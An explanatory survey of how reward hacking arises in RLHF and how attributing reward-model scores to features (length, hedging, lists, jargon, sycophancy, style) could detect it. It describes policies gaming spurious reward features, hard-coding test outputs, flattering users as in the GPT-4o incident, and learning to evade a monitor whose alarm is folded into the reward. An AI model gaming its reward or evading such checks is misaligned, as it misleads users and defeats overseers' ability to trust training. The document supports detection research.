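# Detecting reward hacking by attributing reward model scores to features of the response

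## How a learned reward is exploited, and what attribution would reveal

Reward hacking in language models happens when training raises a model's score without improving the quality the score stands in for. The score often comes from a separate reward model trained on human comparisons between answers, which can reward features that have little to do with a good answer, such as length or agreement with the user. One proposed safeguard is to attribute each score to features of the response, track those attributions during training, and raise an alarm when the wrong features start to account for the reward. Researchers have built and tested several parts of this safeguard, mostly in audits after the fact and in controlled experiments, but the complete alarm inside a live training run is still a proposal.

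### Where the score comes from

The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions, then collect people's preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimize the language model against the reward model. The language model being optimized is called the policy, and each response it produces during training is called a rollout.

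To make a reward model, developers take a language model and attach a small linear layer, which turns the model's final hidden state (the vector of numbers it has computed by the end of the response) into a single score. Nobody tells it what score a response deserves. The data hold only comparisons: for a prompt $x$, someone chose response $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of pairwise contests, links scores to choices:

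$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the dataset. If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance of the human choice is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the chance rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13.

The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 5 points to every response to a given prompt changes nothing, so a raw score means nothing on its own. The formula also omits the annotators' reasons. Suppose they often chose the longer answer because it contained a detail missing from the shorter one. A reward model that tracks detail and one that tracks word count may then fit the data about equally well. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) stresses that a larger sample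 does not resolve this ambiguity. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding et al., 2025) calls the result reward misgeneralization, meaning that the reward model fits features of the preference data that fail to capture what people preferred. Audits have measured several such biases in reward models that developers use.

### How the policy learns from the score

Optimizing the policy for score alone tends to wreck it, so most RLHF recipes add a penalty for moving away from the starting point. Write $\tilde R$ for the reward model's score, $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. Training then maximizes

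$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\tilde R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big]$$

where the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the frozen copy, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. This objective has a known optimum:

$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(\tilde R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

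The optimal policy reweights the responses that the starting policy already gave. If one response scores $d$ points higher than another, its odds relative to the other grow by a factor of $e^{d/\beta}$. If $\beta = 0.1$ and padding adds 0.3 points to an answer's score, the factor is $e^3$, or about 20. A bias that looks small on the reward model's scale can therefore change the policy substantially, although real runs stop short of the optimum. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models dropped the KL penalty as their runs grew longer and their rewards became less prone to over-optimization.

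A widely used algorithm for this stage is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the policy samples a group of $G$ responses, the reward model scores all of them, and each response receives an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The *DeepSeekMath* run used 64 responses per question and a KL coefficient of 0.04.

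Because of this arithmetic, attribution should explain the differences between rollouts in a group more than the level of any one score. Whatever all the rollouts in a group share cancels out, so if all 64 run to 400 tokens (word pieces), the length bonus has no effect on the update. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, can magnify small differences. If four rollouts of equal quality earn length bonuses of 0.00, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 points, their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as if the bonuses had been a hundred times larger. A breakdown of the raw scores would show length as negligible, even though it decided the entire update for that prompt.

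### Proxy reward, true reward and spurious features

The reward model's score is a proxy for the true reward, which is the quality the designers wanted. Nobody can compute the true reward directly, so the designers estimate it through human judgments or tasks with known answers. Lambert describes a typical over-optimized run, in which the proxy climbs throughout while quality rises, peaks and then declines. Unlike a model that overfits by memorizing its training examples, the policy does get better at earning the score, possibly on new prompts too, but the score is a flawed measure of quality.

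*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, and proves that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant. Practically any useful proxy is therefore hackable in principle, but we still have to find out whether a given run is hacking it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking as occurring when the optimized policy earns less true reward than the policy it started from. This threshold is clear, but a monitor that relied on it would detect hacking late. A run that gained ten points of quality and then lost six to padding would still be above it. Monitoring requires the broader definition, which counts any way of raising the proxy reward without raising the true reward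 as hacking.

A spurious feature is a property of the response that changes the proxy reward without contributing to quality. Lamparth and colleagues define this more precisely for a fixed set of responses, calling a feature spurious if its value does not change the expected true reward once the prompt and the other listed features are known. This definition is awkward to apply to length, because longer answers sometimes contain steps that shorter ones omit. Unless another feature on the list captures those steps, length counts as relevant, which Lamparth and colleagues accept as a conservative error.

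### Which rewards allow attribution

A learned reward model suits attribution best because it returns a graded number and the last step of its computation is a weighted sum. Anyone with the model's weights can split the score into the contributions that make it up, and anyone who can only query the model can edit a response and score it again. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for the method that uses the weights, points out that outsiders cannot apply such tools to the proprietary reward models in the leading labs' training pipelines. The labs could apply them to their own models.

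Many developers now use an LLM judge instead, a language model that grades responses according to written instructions, which often include a rubric. One rubric that Lambert reproduces has ten criteria for a museum curator's proposal, from "exactly five distinct artifacts" to clear organization. A judge has no linear reward layer, so methods that look inside the reward model do not carry over directly, but rewriting a response and grading it again still works. The rubric also breaks the grade down by declared criteria, but this may not show which features of the response the judge relied on, since it might mark "well organized" as met because the response has headings. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses a detector that reads rollouts, rubrics and total scores, with no access to the decomposition of the reward,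 and tries to locate the training step at which hacking began.

There is little to attribute when a programmatic test sets the reward. A checker extracts the final answer and compares it with the correct one, or runs a function against known inputs, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Extra length cannot affect an exact match. Lambert considers models robust to over-optimization in these domains, which seems too strong for code, since a program can pass its tests by hard-coding the expected outputs. Attributing the reward to features would not reveal this, but reading the program would.

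### Bias, reliance and exploitation

Three facts are easy to confuse: the reward model has a bias, a particular score relied on that bias, and the policy is learning to exploit it. A reward model that adds 0.2 points for every 100 extra tokens, whatever they contain, has a bias. Lamparth and colleagues measure such biases as linear reliance, the coefficients of the best linear prediction of the reward from a list of features. These coefficients depend on both the reward model and the set of responses used, so they can differ on another set.

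Suppose the policy answers a medical question twice, once correctly and once incorrectly, using 150 tokens each time. The correct answer scores 3 points higher. The reward model still has its length bias, but the bias contributes nothing to this gap because the two answers are the same length.

On another prompt, two rollouts give the same advice, but one repeats it and uses 400 tokens instead of 150. The longer one scores 0.5 points higher, entirely because of the reward model's length bias. Even so, the policy may not be learning to pad. In most groups, the longest rollouts may also contain errors that lower their scores by a full point, leaving them below the group's average, so the updates push length down. Exploitation begins when padded responses tend to score above average across many groups, and responses grow longer from step to step while their quality stays the same.

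Growing length also does not prove that the reward model has a length bias. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the work behind Dr. GRPO, a revised version of GRPO, identified a bias in GRPO's objective that can favor longer responses. A policy could therefore produce longer responses even if the reward model's scores do not depend on length. In reasoning training, according to Lambert, longer outputs accompany better results. A chart of average length looks the same in all these cases, but attribution would help distinguish them by showing whether the reward for length is growing along with the length.

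Inspecting the reward model alone also cannot settle whether exploitation will follow. Lamparth and colleagues prove that changing only the starting policy can produce anything from a real improvement to a loss of true reward, even when the reward model, a correction to it and every test result on a fixed set of responses stay the same. The optimum formula above makes this plausible because optimization can amplify only what the starting policy sometimes produces.

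### From attribution to alarm

The proposed monitor works in five steps, each of which depends on a different assumption. Someone names the features to watch, a method attributes each rollout's score to them, a program aggregates the attributions over many rollouts, an alarm goes off if the aggregate passes some threshold, and the developers or the training code respond.

To detect reward hacking, the list of features must include the one the policy will exploit, and someone must have judged that feature spurious. Length and flattery are obvious candidates, but OpenAI's *where the goblins came from* describes removing a "goblin-affine" signal from the reward, a feature that presumably nobody had listed. Sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's internal activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, can find features that nobody thought of, but someone must then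 work out what each one means.

The attribution has to match how the score would change if only that feature changed. It is not enough for the contributions to add up to the score. Nadaf splits scores exactly into contributions from a reward model's internal components, and finds that a large contribution does not mean the score depends on that component. *IR$^3$* (2026) covers this link and part of the alarm. It averages each internal feature's contribution over hacked examples and flags the feature if the average is positive and more than two standard deviations above that feature's usual level. Comparing with the usual level avoids flagging features such as helpfulness, which contribute heavily everywhere. But the procedure needs examples already known to be hacked, which a monitor in a live run would not have for a new kind of hack.

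Aggregation has to use the policy's current outputs. Nadaf's sketch of a training-time monitor, which the library does not yet implement, runs a fixed set of diagnostic probes at regular intervals. That makes sense while the reward model is still being trained. Once developers freeze the reward model and train the policy against it, fixed probes will give the same results every time, and only new rollouts can show a change.

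An alarm for reward hacking is useful only if it can distinguish hacking from the ordinary changes of a policy that is improving. Miao and colleagues propose a signal for a whole training run that doesn't require named features. They measure how far each rollout's internal representation lies from those of the model before reinforcement learning, flag outliers at a significance level such as 0.01, and track the share of rollouts flagged. Developers could use this share to decide when to stop training early. If the method's statistical assumption holds, about 1% of ordinary responses will be flagged. Developers could infer from a rise above that rate that the policy is producing unusual responses, but not which feature is responsible. Attribution is supposed to identify that feature.

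Finally, the developers' response to an alarm has to reduce the hacking rather than shift it elsewhere. Developers can stop the run, correct the reward model, subtract reward from flagged rollouts, or drop those rollouts from the update. Subtracting reward makes the alarm part of the proxy, so training then also rewards the policy for evading the alarm.

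## Which surface features reward models respond to

An alarm for spurious features needs a list of features to watch, and most candidates come from audits of reward models with public weights. In a typical audit, researchers change one property of a response, keep the rest as close to the original as they can, and check whether the score changes. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this for five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Three are from the Skywork V2 series and share a training pipeline but start from different base models. The other two are a model from AllenAI and an older model built on the DeBERTa network. One of the Skywork models, Skywork-Llama-8B, led RewardBench 2, a standard test of whether reward models rank good answers above bad ones. All five models had biases, but these varied widely in size and sometimes in direction, so biases found in one reward model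 need to be tested again in others.

### Length

Length is the surface feature that researchers have studied longest. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO on three preference datasets: long-form answers from WebGPT, technical answers from Stack Exchange, and synthetic conversations from RLCD. Average responses grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack Exchange, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To find out how much of the gain in reward came from length, the researchers grouped responses into 20-token length bins and compared scores before and after training within each bin. Within bins, only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange, where the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit.

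Singhal and colleagues then dropped the reward model and rewarded the policy for getting close to a target length. On WebGPT, this policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. On the other two datasets, it did one point better than the policy trained on the learned reward. The judges were language models simulating humans, and they may favor long answers. Such a bias can't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight WebGPT answers from the starting model gave longer responses than the length-trained policy (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to write longer answers.

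A slight preference for longer answers in the data was enough to produce a strong length bias. Annotators preferred the longer WebGPT answer in 55.7% of pairs, yet the reward model's scores for responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.72 with length. During training, the reward models gave each response in most pairs a probability near 50% of being preferred, and their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer response.

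Developers have since tried to remove this bias, and some have overcorrected. Fein and colleagues took grade-school math problems from GSM8K and sampled a correct and an incorrect answer to each, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. A language model then expanded the correct answers to an average of 477 words. A reward model with no length bias should rank the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often in both versions. DeBERTa did so 49.5% of the time when the correct answer was concise, which is about chance, and 83.7% when it was verbose. All four newer models did worse with the verbose answer. AllenAI's fell from 81.2% to 56.2%, close to chance. A policy trained against such a model might gain reward by leaving out useful steps, and a monitor built to catch padding would miss this.

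The newer models don't penalize length everywhere. On the mixed prompts of RewardBench 2, Skywork-Llama-8B's scores still rise with length, at a correlation of 0.27, although the better answers there may be longer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found the familiar bias toward longer responses in four reward models trained on an earlier Skywork dataset. These models scored a lengthened response above its shorter version 60% of the time, while people preferred the lengthened one 34% of the time. A monitor can therefore use a finding of length bias only if the finding specifies the direction of the bias, the reward model and the set of prompts.

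### Finding a bias inside the model and removing it

Fein and colleagues also asked which biases a very simple repair can remove. Their tool, the difference-of-means probe, relies on the idea that a concept such as verbosity corresponds roughly to a direction in the model's internal activations. They run verbose and concise answers to the same questions through the reward model and record the final hidden state $h$, just before the layer that computes the score. They average the states of each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length one:

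$$p = \frac{\bar h_{\text{verbose}} - \bar h_{\text{concise}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{verbose}} - \bar h_{\text{concise}} \rVert}$$

Whatever the two groups have in common, such as the questions, cancels in the subtraction. To remove the bias, they subtract from every new hidden state the part that lies along $p$:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes everything along that direction. If the score is a weighted sum of the hidden state with weights $w$, the correction lowers it by $\alpha\,(w^\top p)(p^\top h)$. For example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $w^\top p = 0.3$, a padded answer with $p^\top h = 4$ loses 1.2 points and a concise one with $p^\top h = 1$ loses 0.3, so the padded answer's advantage shrinks by 0.9 points. The correction requires no retraining, and building the probe takes about 500 examples for most of the datasets.

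The share of GSM8K problems on which each model ranked the correct answer above the incorrect one changed as follows:

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Verbose, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
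| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The repair closed most of the gap for three of the newer models but little of it for Skywork-Llama-8B. Without the length direction, DeBERTa's accuracy in ranking verbose answers was roughly at chance, no better than its accuracy on concise ones, so its apparent skill on verbose answers had come from their length.

Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues accept any loss reliably smaller than five points, which is generous, since about five points separate the top five models on that leaderboard. When they used the corrected models to pick the best of 64 answers to new GSM8K problems, mean accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Picking among finished answers is a much weaker form of optimization than training, so these tests cannot show whether a policy trained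 against the corrected models would learn to exploit another bias.

Fein and colleagues sort biases by how they respond to a linear correction. They place length, expressed uncertainty and answer position among the biases it can reduce, and sycophancy and model style among those that resist it. The sorting is meant to be practical, and they do not claim that the first group is strictly linear inside the model.

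### Expressed confidence

Fein and colleagues tested hedging by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of an answer and changing nothing else. A sensible reward model that can do the task should score a direct correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one. The models mostly scored direct answers above hedged ones, whether or not the answer was right. On multiple-choice GSM8K questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged wrong answer above the direct wrong one less than 1% of the time. The one exception was AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, a trivia-style dataset.

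The bias was strong enough to change which answer scored higher. When only the correct answer contained the hedge, the models' accuracy at ranking it above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. A policy could therefore raise its reward by sounding certain about answers it is likely to get wrong.

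Removing the uncertainty direction brought the average penalty to between −3.6 and 1.8 points. Fein and colleagues checked whether it did so by making the models favor hedging indiscriminately. After the removal, a model still favored the direct version on questions where it ranked the plain answers correctly, and usually favored the hedged version where it ranked them wrongly. The corrected scores therefore tracked, at least loosely, which questions the model could get right.

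A second test shows the risk of removing too much. The researchers appended a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer, then measured the correlation between a model scoring the high-confidence label highest and being able to answer the question. Fully removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing them at half strength left the Llama model's correlation unchanged. The directions evidently carried useful information about correctness in that model.

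Reward models may even favor expressions of uncertainty that include a number. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used an automated search on 50 pairs of responses scored by a Mistral-based reward model and listed "quantified uncertainty" among six candidate biases, along with redundant elaboration and prestigious language. This evidence is tentative because it comes from few pairs and a different reward model, but it suggests that a monitor should not treat all hedging as one feature.

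### Formatting, jargon and vagueness

Showing that a reward model favors a feature is not enough to call it biased, because people may favor the same feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore collected human judgments on the pairs of answers they gave to the models. They studied length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 prompts for each. They used a language model to rewrite answers, producing pairs that differed mainly in one feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided, except for vagueness, where the prompts needed expert knowledge and the researchers judged the pairs themselves. They report how often a model favors the version with more of the feature (skew) and how often its choice conflicts with the human majority (miscalibration).

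Biases rank very differently by how often reward models favor a feature than by how often the models disagree with people. Lists look worst by the first measure, since the four reward models favored the version with a list 89.5% of the time. People favored it about as often, and the models disagreed with them on only about one pair in eight. The models favored the version with more jargon just 47.5% of the time, but people chose it only 20.9% of the time, and models and people disagreed on more than half of the pairs. Vagueness was about as bad. In one example, a prompt asked how researchers had studied a problem in language processing, and the reward models scored an answer that went through broad headings above one with technical detail. People preferred the detailed answer.

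Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Some of that disagreement is noise in the human judgments. Agreement among annotators ranged from 72% on length to 86% on vagueness, excluding ties and three-way splits.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these biases in 2,500 pairs of the Skywork training data. When only one response used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%, a slight preference similar to the one for length in WebGPT. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of 0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices. The models had turned small regularities in the data into strong preferences, some of which people did not share. The researchers suggest that jargon in ordinary data appears alongside other qualities, whereas a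 rewrite isolates it and makes it more noticeable. If so, annotators may have chosen responses for their expertise, while the reward models learned to reward the jargon that accompanied it.

Formatting preferences also depend on the prompt. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) measured them in Skywork-Llama-8B, which Fein and colleagues also tested. Adding a list changed the score by an average of 0.02 points on a broad mix of prompts, but added 2.30 points on requests for how-to guides. Bold text raised scores in both settings and emojis lowered them. An attribution averaged over all prompts could therefore show no effect of lists even if the policy received a large bonus for them on one kind of request. Part of that bonus may be deserved, since numbered steps suit a how-to guide.

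### Answer position

These reward models score one response at a time, so position here means the correct option's place in a list inside the prompt. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option through places A to D and compared accuracy. The standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four places was 27.7 points on GSM8K questions. Skywork-Llama-8B's was 7.6 points on GSM8K and less than one point on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. When the options were in a running sentence, DeBERTa did better with the correct one last, and the other models generally did better with it first.

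The evidence that position bias is removable comes mostly from DeBERTa, where the correction cut the variation on GSM8K from 27.7 to 4.3 points. The variation fell from 10.8 to 7.9 points for AllenAI's model and barely changed for the smallest Skywork model. Few open-ended requests include a list of options, so position is probably a low priority for monitoring ordinary chat.

### Sycophancy

According to Fein and colleagues, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that preference models often score a response that agrees with the user above a correct one. Fein and colleagues tested whether newer models still do this. They kept only questions on which a reward model gave the correct answer the highest score, then added a suggested answer to the user's message. When the suggestion was wrong, Skywork-Qwen-8B agreed with the user 24% of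 the time, Skywork-Llama-8B 31%, AllenAI's model 58% and DeBERTa 63%. When the suggestion was right, AllenAI's model agreed 99.6% of the time but DeBERTa only 60%. A correct suggestion should not lower accuracy on questions a model has already answered correctly, so much of DeBERTa's behavior here may be instability rather than deference to the user.

The linear correction could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses. This makes sense because agreeing with a user who is right is part of a good answer, and the direction that separates agreement from disagreement includes agreement with both right and wrong suggestions.

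Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote responses in a more flattering tone, adding validation and mirroring the user's language. Reward models favored the flattering version slightly less often than people did, but LLM judges favored it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, against about 50% for people. Replacing a reward model with an LLM judge could therefore make the flattery worse. Praising a question and endorsing a false claim are both called sycophancy, but they are different behaviors and a monitor should track them separately.

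In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in a product that 500 million people used each week, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

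On this account, auditing each signal separately could have revealed no problem, because the problem came from how the signals were combined. Attribution would have had to cover the total reward, showing both how much came from user ratings and how much came from agreeing with the user. OpenAI describes no such breakdown. The model did well in automated evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. But user approval was now part of the reward, so testing the model by user approval was likely to repeat the error. Some expert testers had said the behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and launched anyway. It began rolling the update back on April 28, three days after completing the release.

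### Resemblance to a particular model's style

Preference datasets contain a great deal of text written by language models, and a reward model may learn to favor the way some of them write. Fein and colleagues estimated how typical a response $y$ is of a language model $m$ from the log-probability that $m$ assigns to it, divided by its length in bytes. Well-written, ordinary text is probable under every model, so they subtracted the median for the other models in a panel of ten:

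$$\Delta s_m = \frac{\log P_m(y \mid x)}{\mathrm{bytes}(y)} - \operatorname*{median}_{k \neq m}\ \frac{\log P_k(y \mid x)}{\mathrm{bytes}(y)}$$

A high value means that the response sounds more like $m$ than like the others. Across 4,800 responses to real user prompts, this measure correlated with every reward model's scores. The correlations were generally weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. These larger correlations correspond to 4% to 16% of the variance in the ranking of rewards.

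This evidence is weaker than that for the other features because the responses came from 24 language models, with no matched pairs to hold quality fixed. If one model writes better answers, responses that resemble its writing deserve higher scores. Fein and colleagues argue that style is entangled with content and comes from many sources that vary with the prompt, which would make it hard to remove with a single direction. This entanglement also makes it hard to tell how much of the correlation is bias.

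### Values inherited from pretraining

Some of a reward model's preferences come from the language model it was built from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. It scored every token in the vocabulary as a reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" An earlier study had compared two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, and found that the Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom".

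Christian and colleagues compared reward models using word lists from psychology and 54 versions of the prompt. Llama-based reward models ranked words about agency, such as "success" and "capability", higher than Gemma-based ones did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about communion, such as "friends" and "relationships", higher. The pattern reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing ever. The base models' probabilities for these words showed the same split before any instruction training.

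To rule out other differences, the researchers trained reward models from both families on identical data with identical settings. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed, and then stopped closing about a third of the way through training on 77,000 comparisons. On another dataset, training on roughly 100,000 comparisons or more reduced it substantially. A third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000. Two reward models trained elsewhere still had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. However, their training included a term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its values.

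Most of these tests use single-word replies, and nobody has yet shown how much such a bias matters when a reward model scores a 300-word answer. But an audit of the preference data alone would miss it.

### When a feature carries real information

Most of the features above, like length, are sometimes signs of a good answer. Singhal and colleagues' experiments with balanced data suggest that the value of length depends on the task. They removed preference pairs until the preferred response was equally likely to be longer or shorter than the rejected one. On Stack Exchange, the resulting policy wrote answers of 148 tokens instead of 257 and beat the standard policy in 57% of comparisons, which means that much of the extra length was unnecessary. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model predicted annotators' choices only 52.6% of the time, down from 61.5%. Since chance is 50%, most of the standard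 model's accuracy above chance had come from length.

Training a reward model to drop a preference that people share can make it worse. When Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned their models to stop favoring lists, the models' disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The margin of error is wide enough that the true change could be zero, but the fine-tuning had little room to help because people liked the lists too.

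Detecting reward hacking therefore means determining whether a feature raised the score more than it should have. Fein and colleagues allow length to affect the score, as long as verbosity doesn't decide between a right and a wrong answer. They can check this because math problems have known solutions. For open-ended writing, somebody has to judge how much the extra length or the list is worth, as Bharadwaj and colleagues' annotators did, and the how-to guides show that this judgment may hold for one kind of prompt and not for another.

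### Searching for features that nobody listed

All the audits so far started from features people had thought to test. Several groups now use language models to propose new ones. In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a language model reads examples without their labels and writes each suspected pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false, such as a check for more than a certain number of list items in a response. A program then runs the code on the whole dataset, keeps the patterns that predict the label, and tests them again on held-out data.

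A search for features that predict the labels in RewardBench 2 recovered several familiar patterns. In the part about staying on topic, nine of the ten strongest features were non-lexical, mainly length and formatting associated with the rejected response. In the safety part, apologetic refusals predicted the chosen response almost perfectly. That pattern may not be spurious, because refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request. In the part on precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features survived, which could mean either that the data held no such patterns or that it held only ones the search's code could not express.

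Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any reward model relies on these patterns, and a model does not necessarily rely on every pattern in its training data. In their work on text classifiers, one combination of words raised the odds of a particular label tenfold in the training data, but neither of the two classifiers they trained on that data depended on it.

Wang and colleagues test the reward model directly. A language model looks at sampled responses with their scores and suggests attributes that might explain the high ones. Other language models rewrite responses to add or remove each attribute $A$, and the researchers compute the average change in reward, $R(A)$, and the share of pairs in which an LLM judge prefers the version with the attribute, $J(A)$. They call the attribute a bias if

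$$R(A) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad J(A) < 0.5,$$

meaning that the reward goes up while the judge likes the result less. The most promising attributes go back to a language model for variations, and the cycle repeats.

The search found an unexpected bias toward extra spaces between words. One response about political opinions happened to contain a typo, which led the language model to propose spelling errors as an attribute. Spelling errors lowered the reward, and so did a variation with repeated words, but extra spaces raised it. In the next round, triple spaces also raised it, although the judge preferred them in only 3% of pairs. More worryingly, on questions about events that never happened, Skywork-Llama-8B gave higher scores to answers with an invented quotation from an official. Wang and colleagues then tested a broader attribute, specific but false details about the event, and found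 that it raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, while the judge preferred such answers 16% of the time.

Of 17 candidates that reached the final test, 10 held up on new prompts for both the reward model and the judge. The judge was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so "undesirable" here mostly reflects its judgment, although the researchers also screened the candidates by hand. Some are debatable, such as suggesting that someone who believes a conspiracy theory talk to a mental health professional if the topic distresses them. *BiasScope* applies a similar cycle of discovery and validation to LLM judges, which may help find blind spots in the judge that carry over into a search like this one.

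Wang and colleagues acknowledge that not every bias found this way will matter in training, since the starting policy may never triple-space its words. They also planted known biases in a reward model and found that the first round of proposals was best at catching them when many of the sampled responses had the feature and many lacked it. A search run on fresh rollouts during training should therefore be most likely to catch a new exploit while it is spreading, and unlikely to catch it once every rollout contains it.

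## Attribution from the outside: regression and rewriting

An audit can show that a reward model tends to favor longer answers, while attribution estimates how many points length added to particular scores. Two kinds of method do this using only the scores, so they also work on a proprietary reward model or an LLM judge. Regression looks for patterns in existing scores. Counterfactual rewriting edits a response, scores the edited copy and compares the two scores.

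### Regressing scores on features

Regression starts by turning each response into a few numbers, such as its length in tokens, or a 1 if it contains a list and a 0 if it doesn't. The next step is to find the weights that best predict the reward from those numbers. Lamparth and colleagues call these weights the linear reliance of the reward $\tilde R$ on the features:

$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\Phi\,\tilde R]$$

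Here $\Phi$ is the column of feature values $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K$ for a response, and $\mathbb{E}_\mu$ is an average over the audit distribution $\mu$, the fixed set of responses under study. The average on the right measures how strongly each feature goes together with the reward. The inverse matrix corrects for overlap between features, so if long responses also tend to contain lists, the formula doesn't give full credit to both length and lists. With a single feature that has had its average subtracted, the formula reduces to the slope of an ordinary least-squares line.

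Every score then splits into feature terms and a remainder:

$$\tilde R(x,y) = \sum_i g_i\,\phi_i(x,y) + \tilde R_\perp(x,y)$$

Suppose the regression gives 0.2 points per 100 tokens and 0.5 points for including a list. A 300-token response with a list then gets 0.6 points for its length and 0.5 for the list. If it scored 4.0, the remainder is 2.9 points, which includes the effects of correctness and everything else left out of the regression. Across the whole set, the remainder has no linear relationship with the features in the regression, but it can be large for any one response.

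Lamparth and colleagues note that adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes $g$, even though it has no effect on the optimal policy. A regression meant for monitoring should therefore compare responses to the same prompt. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did this with 160,800 pairs of replies from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, which records human choices about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4-turbo labeled each reply for 19 yes-or-no features. Two were the values that the dataset is supposed to teach, and the other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were possible side effects. The regression was

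$$r(t_i) = \alpha_i + \sum_\tau \beta_\tau\, t_i(\tau) + \varepsilon_i$$

where $t_i$ is either reply in pair $i$, $t_i(\tau)$ is 1 if the reply has feature $\tau$, and $\alpha_i$ absorbs whatever the two replies share. Revel and colleagues call the coefficient $\beta_\tau$ the feature imprint.

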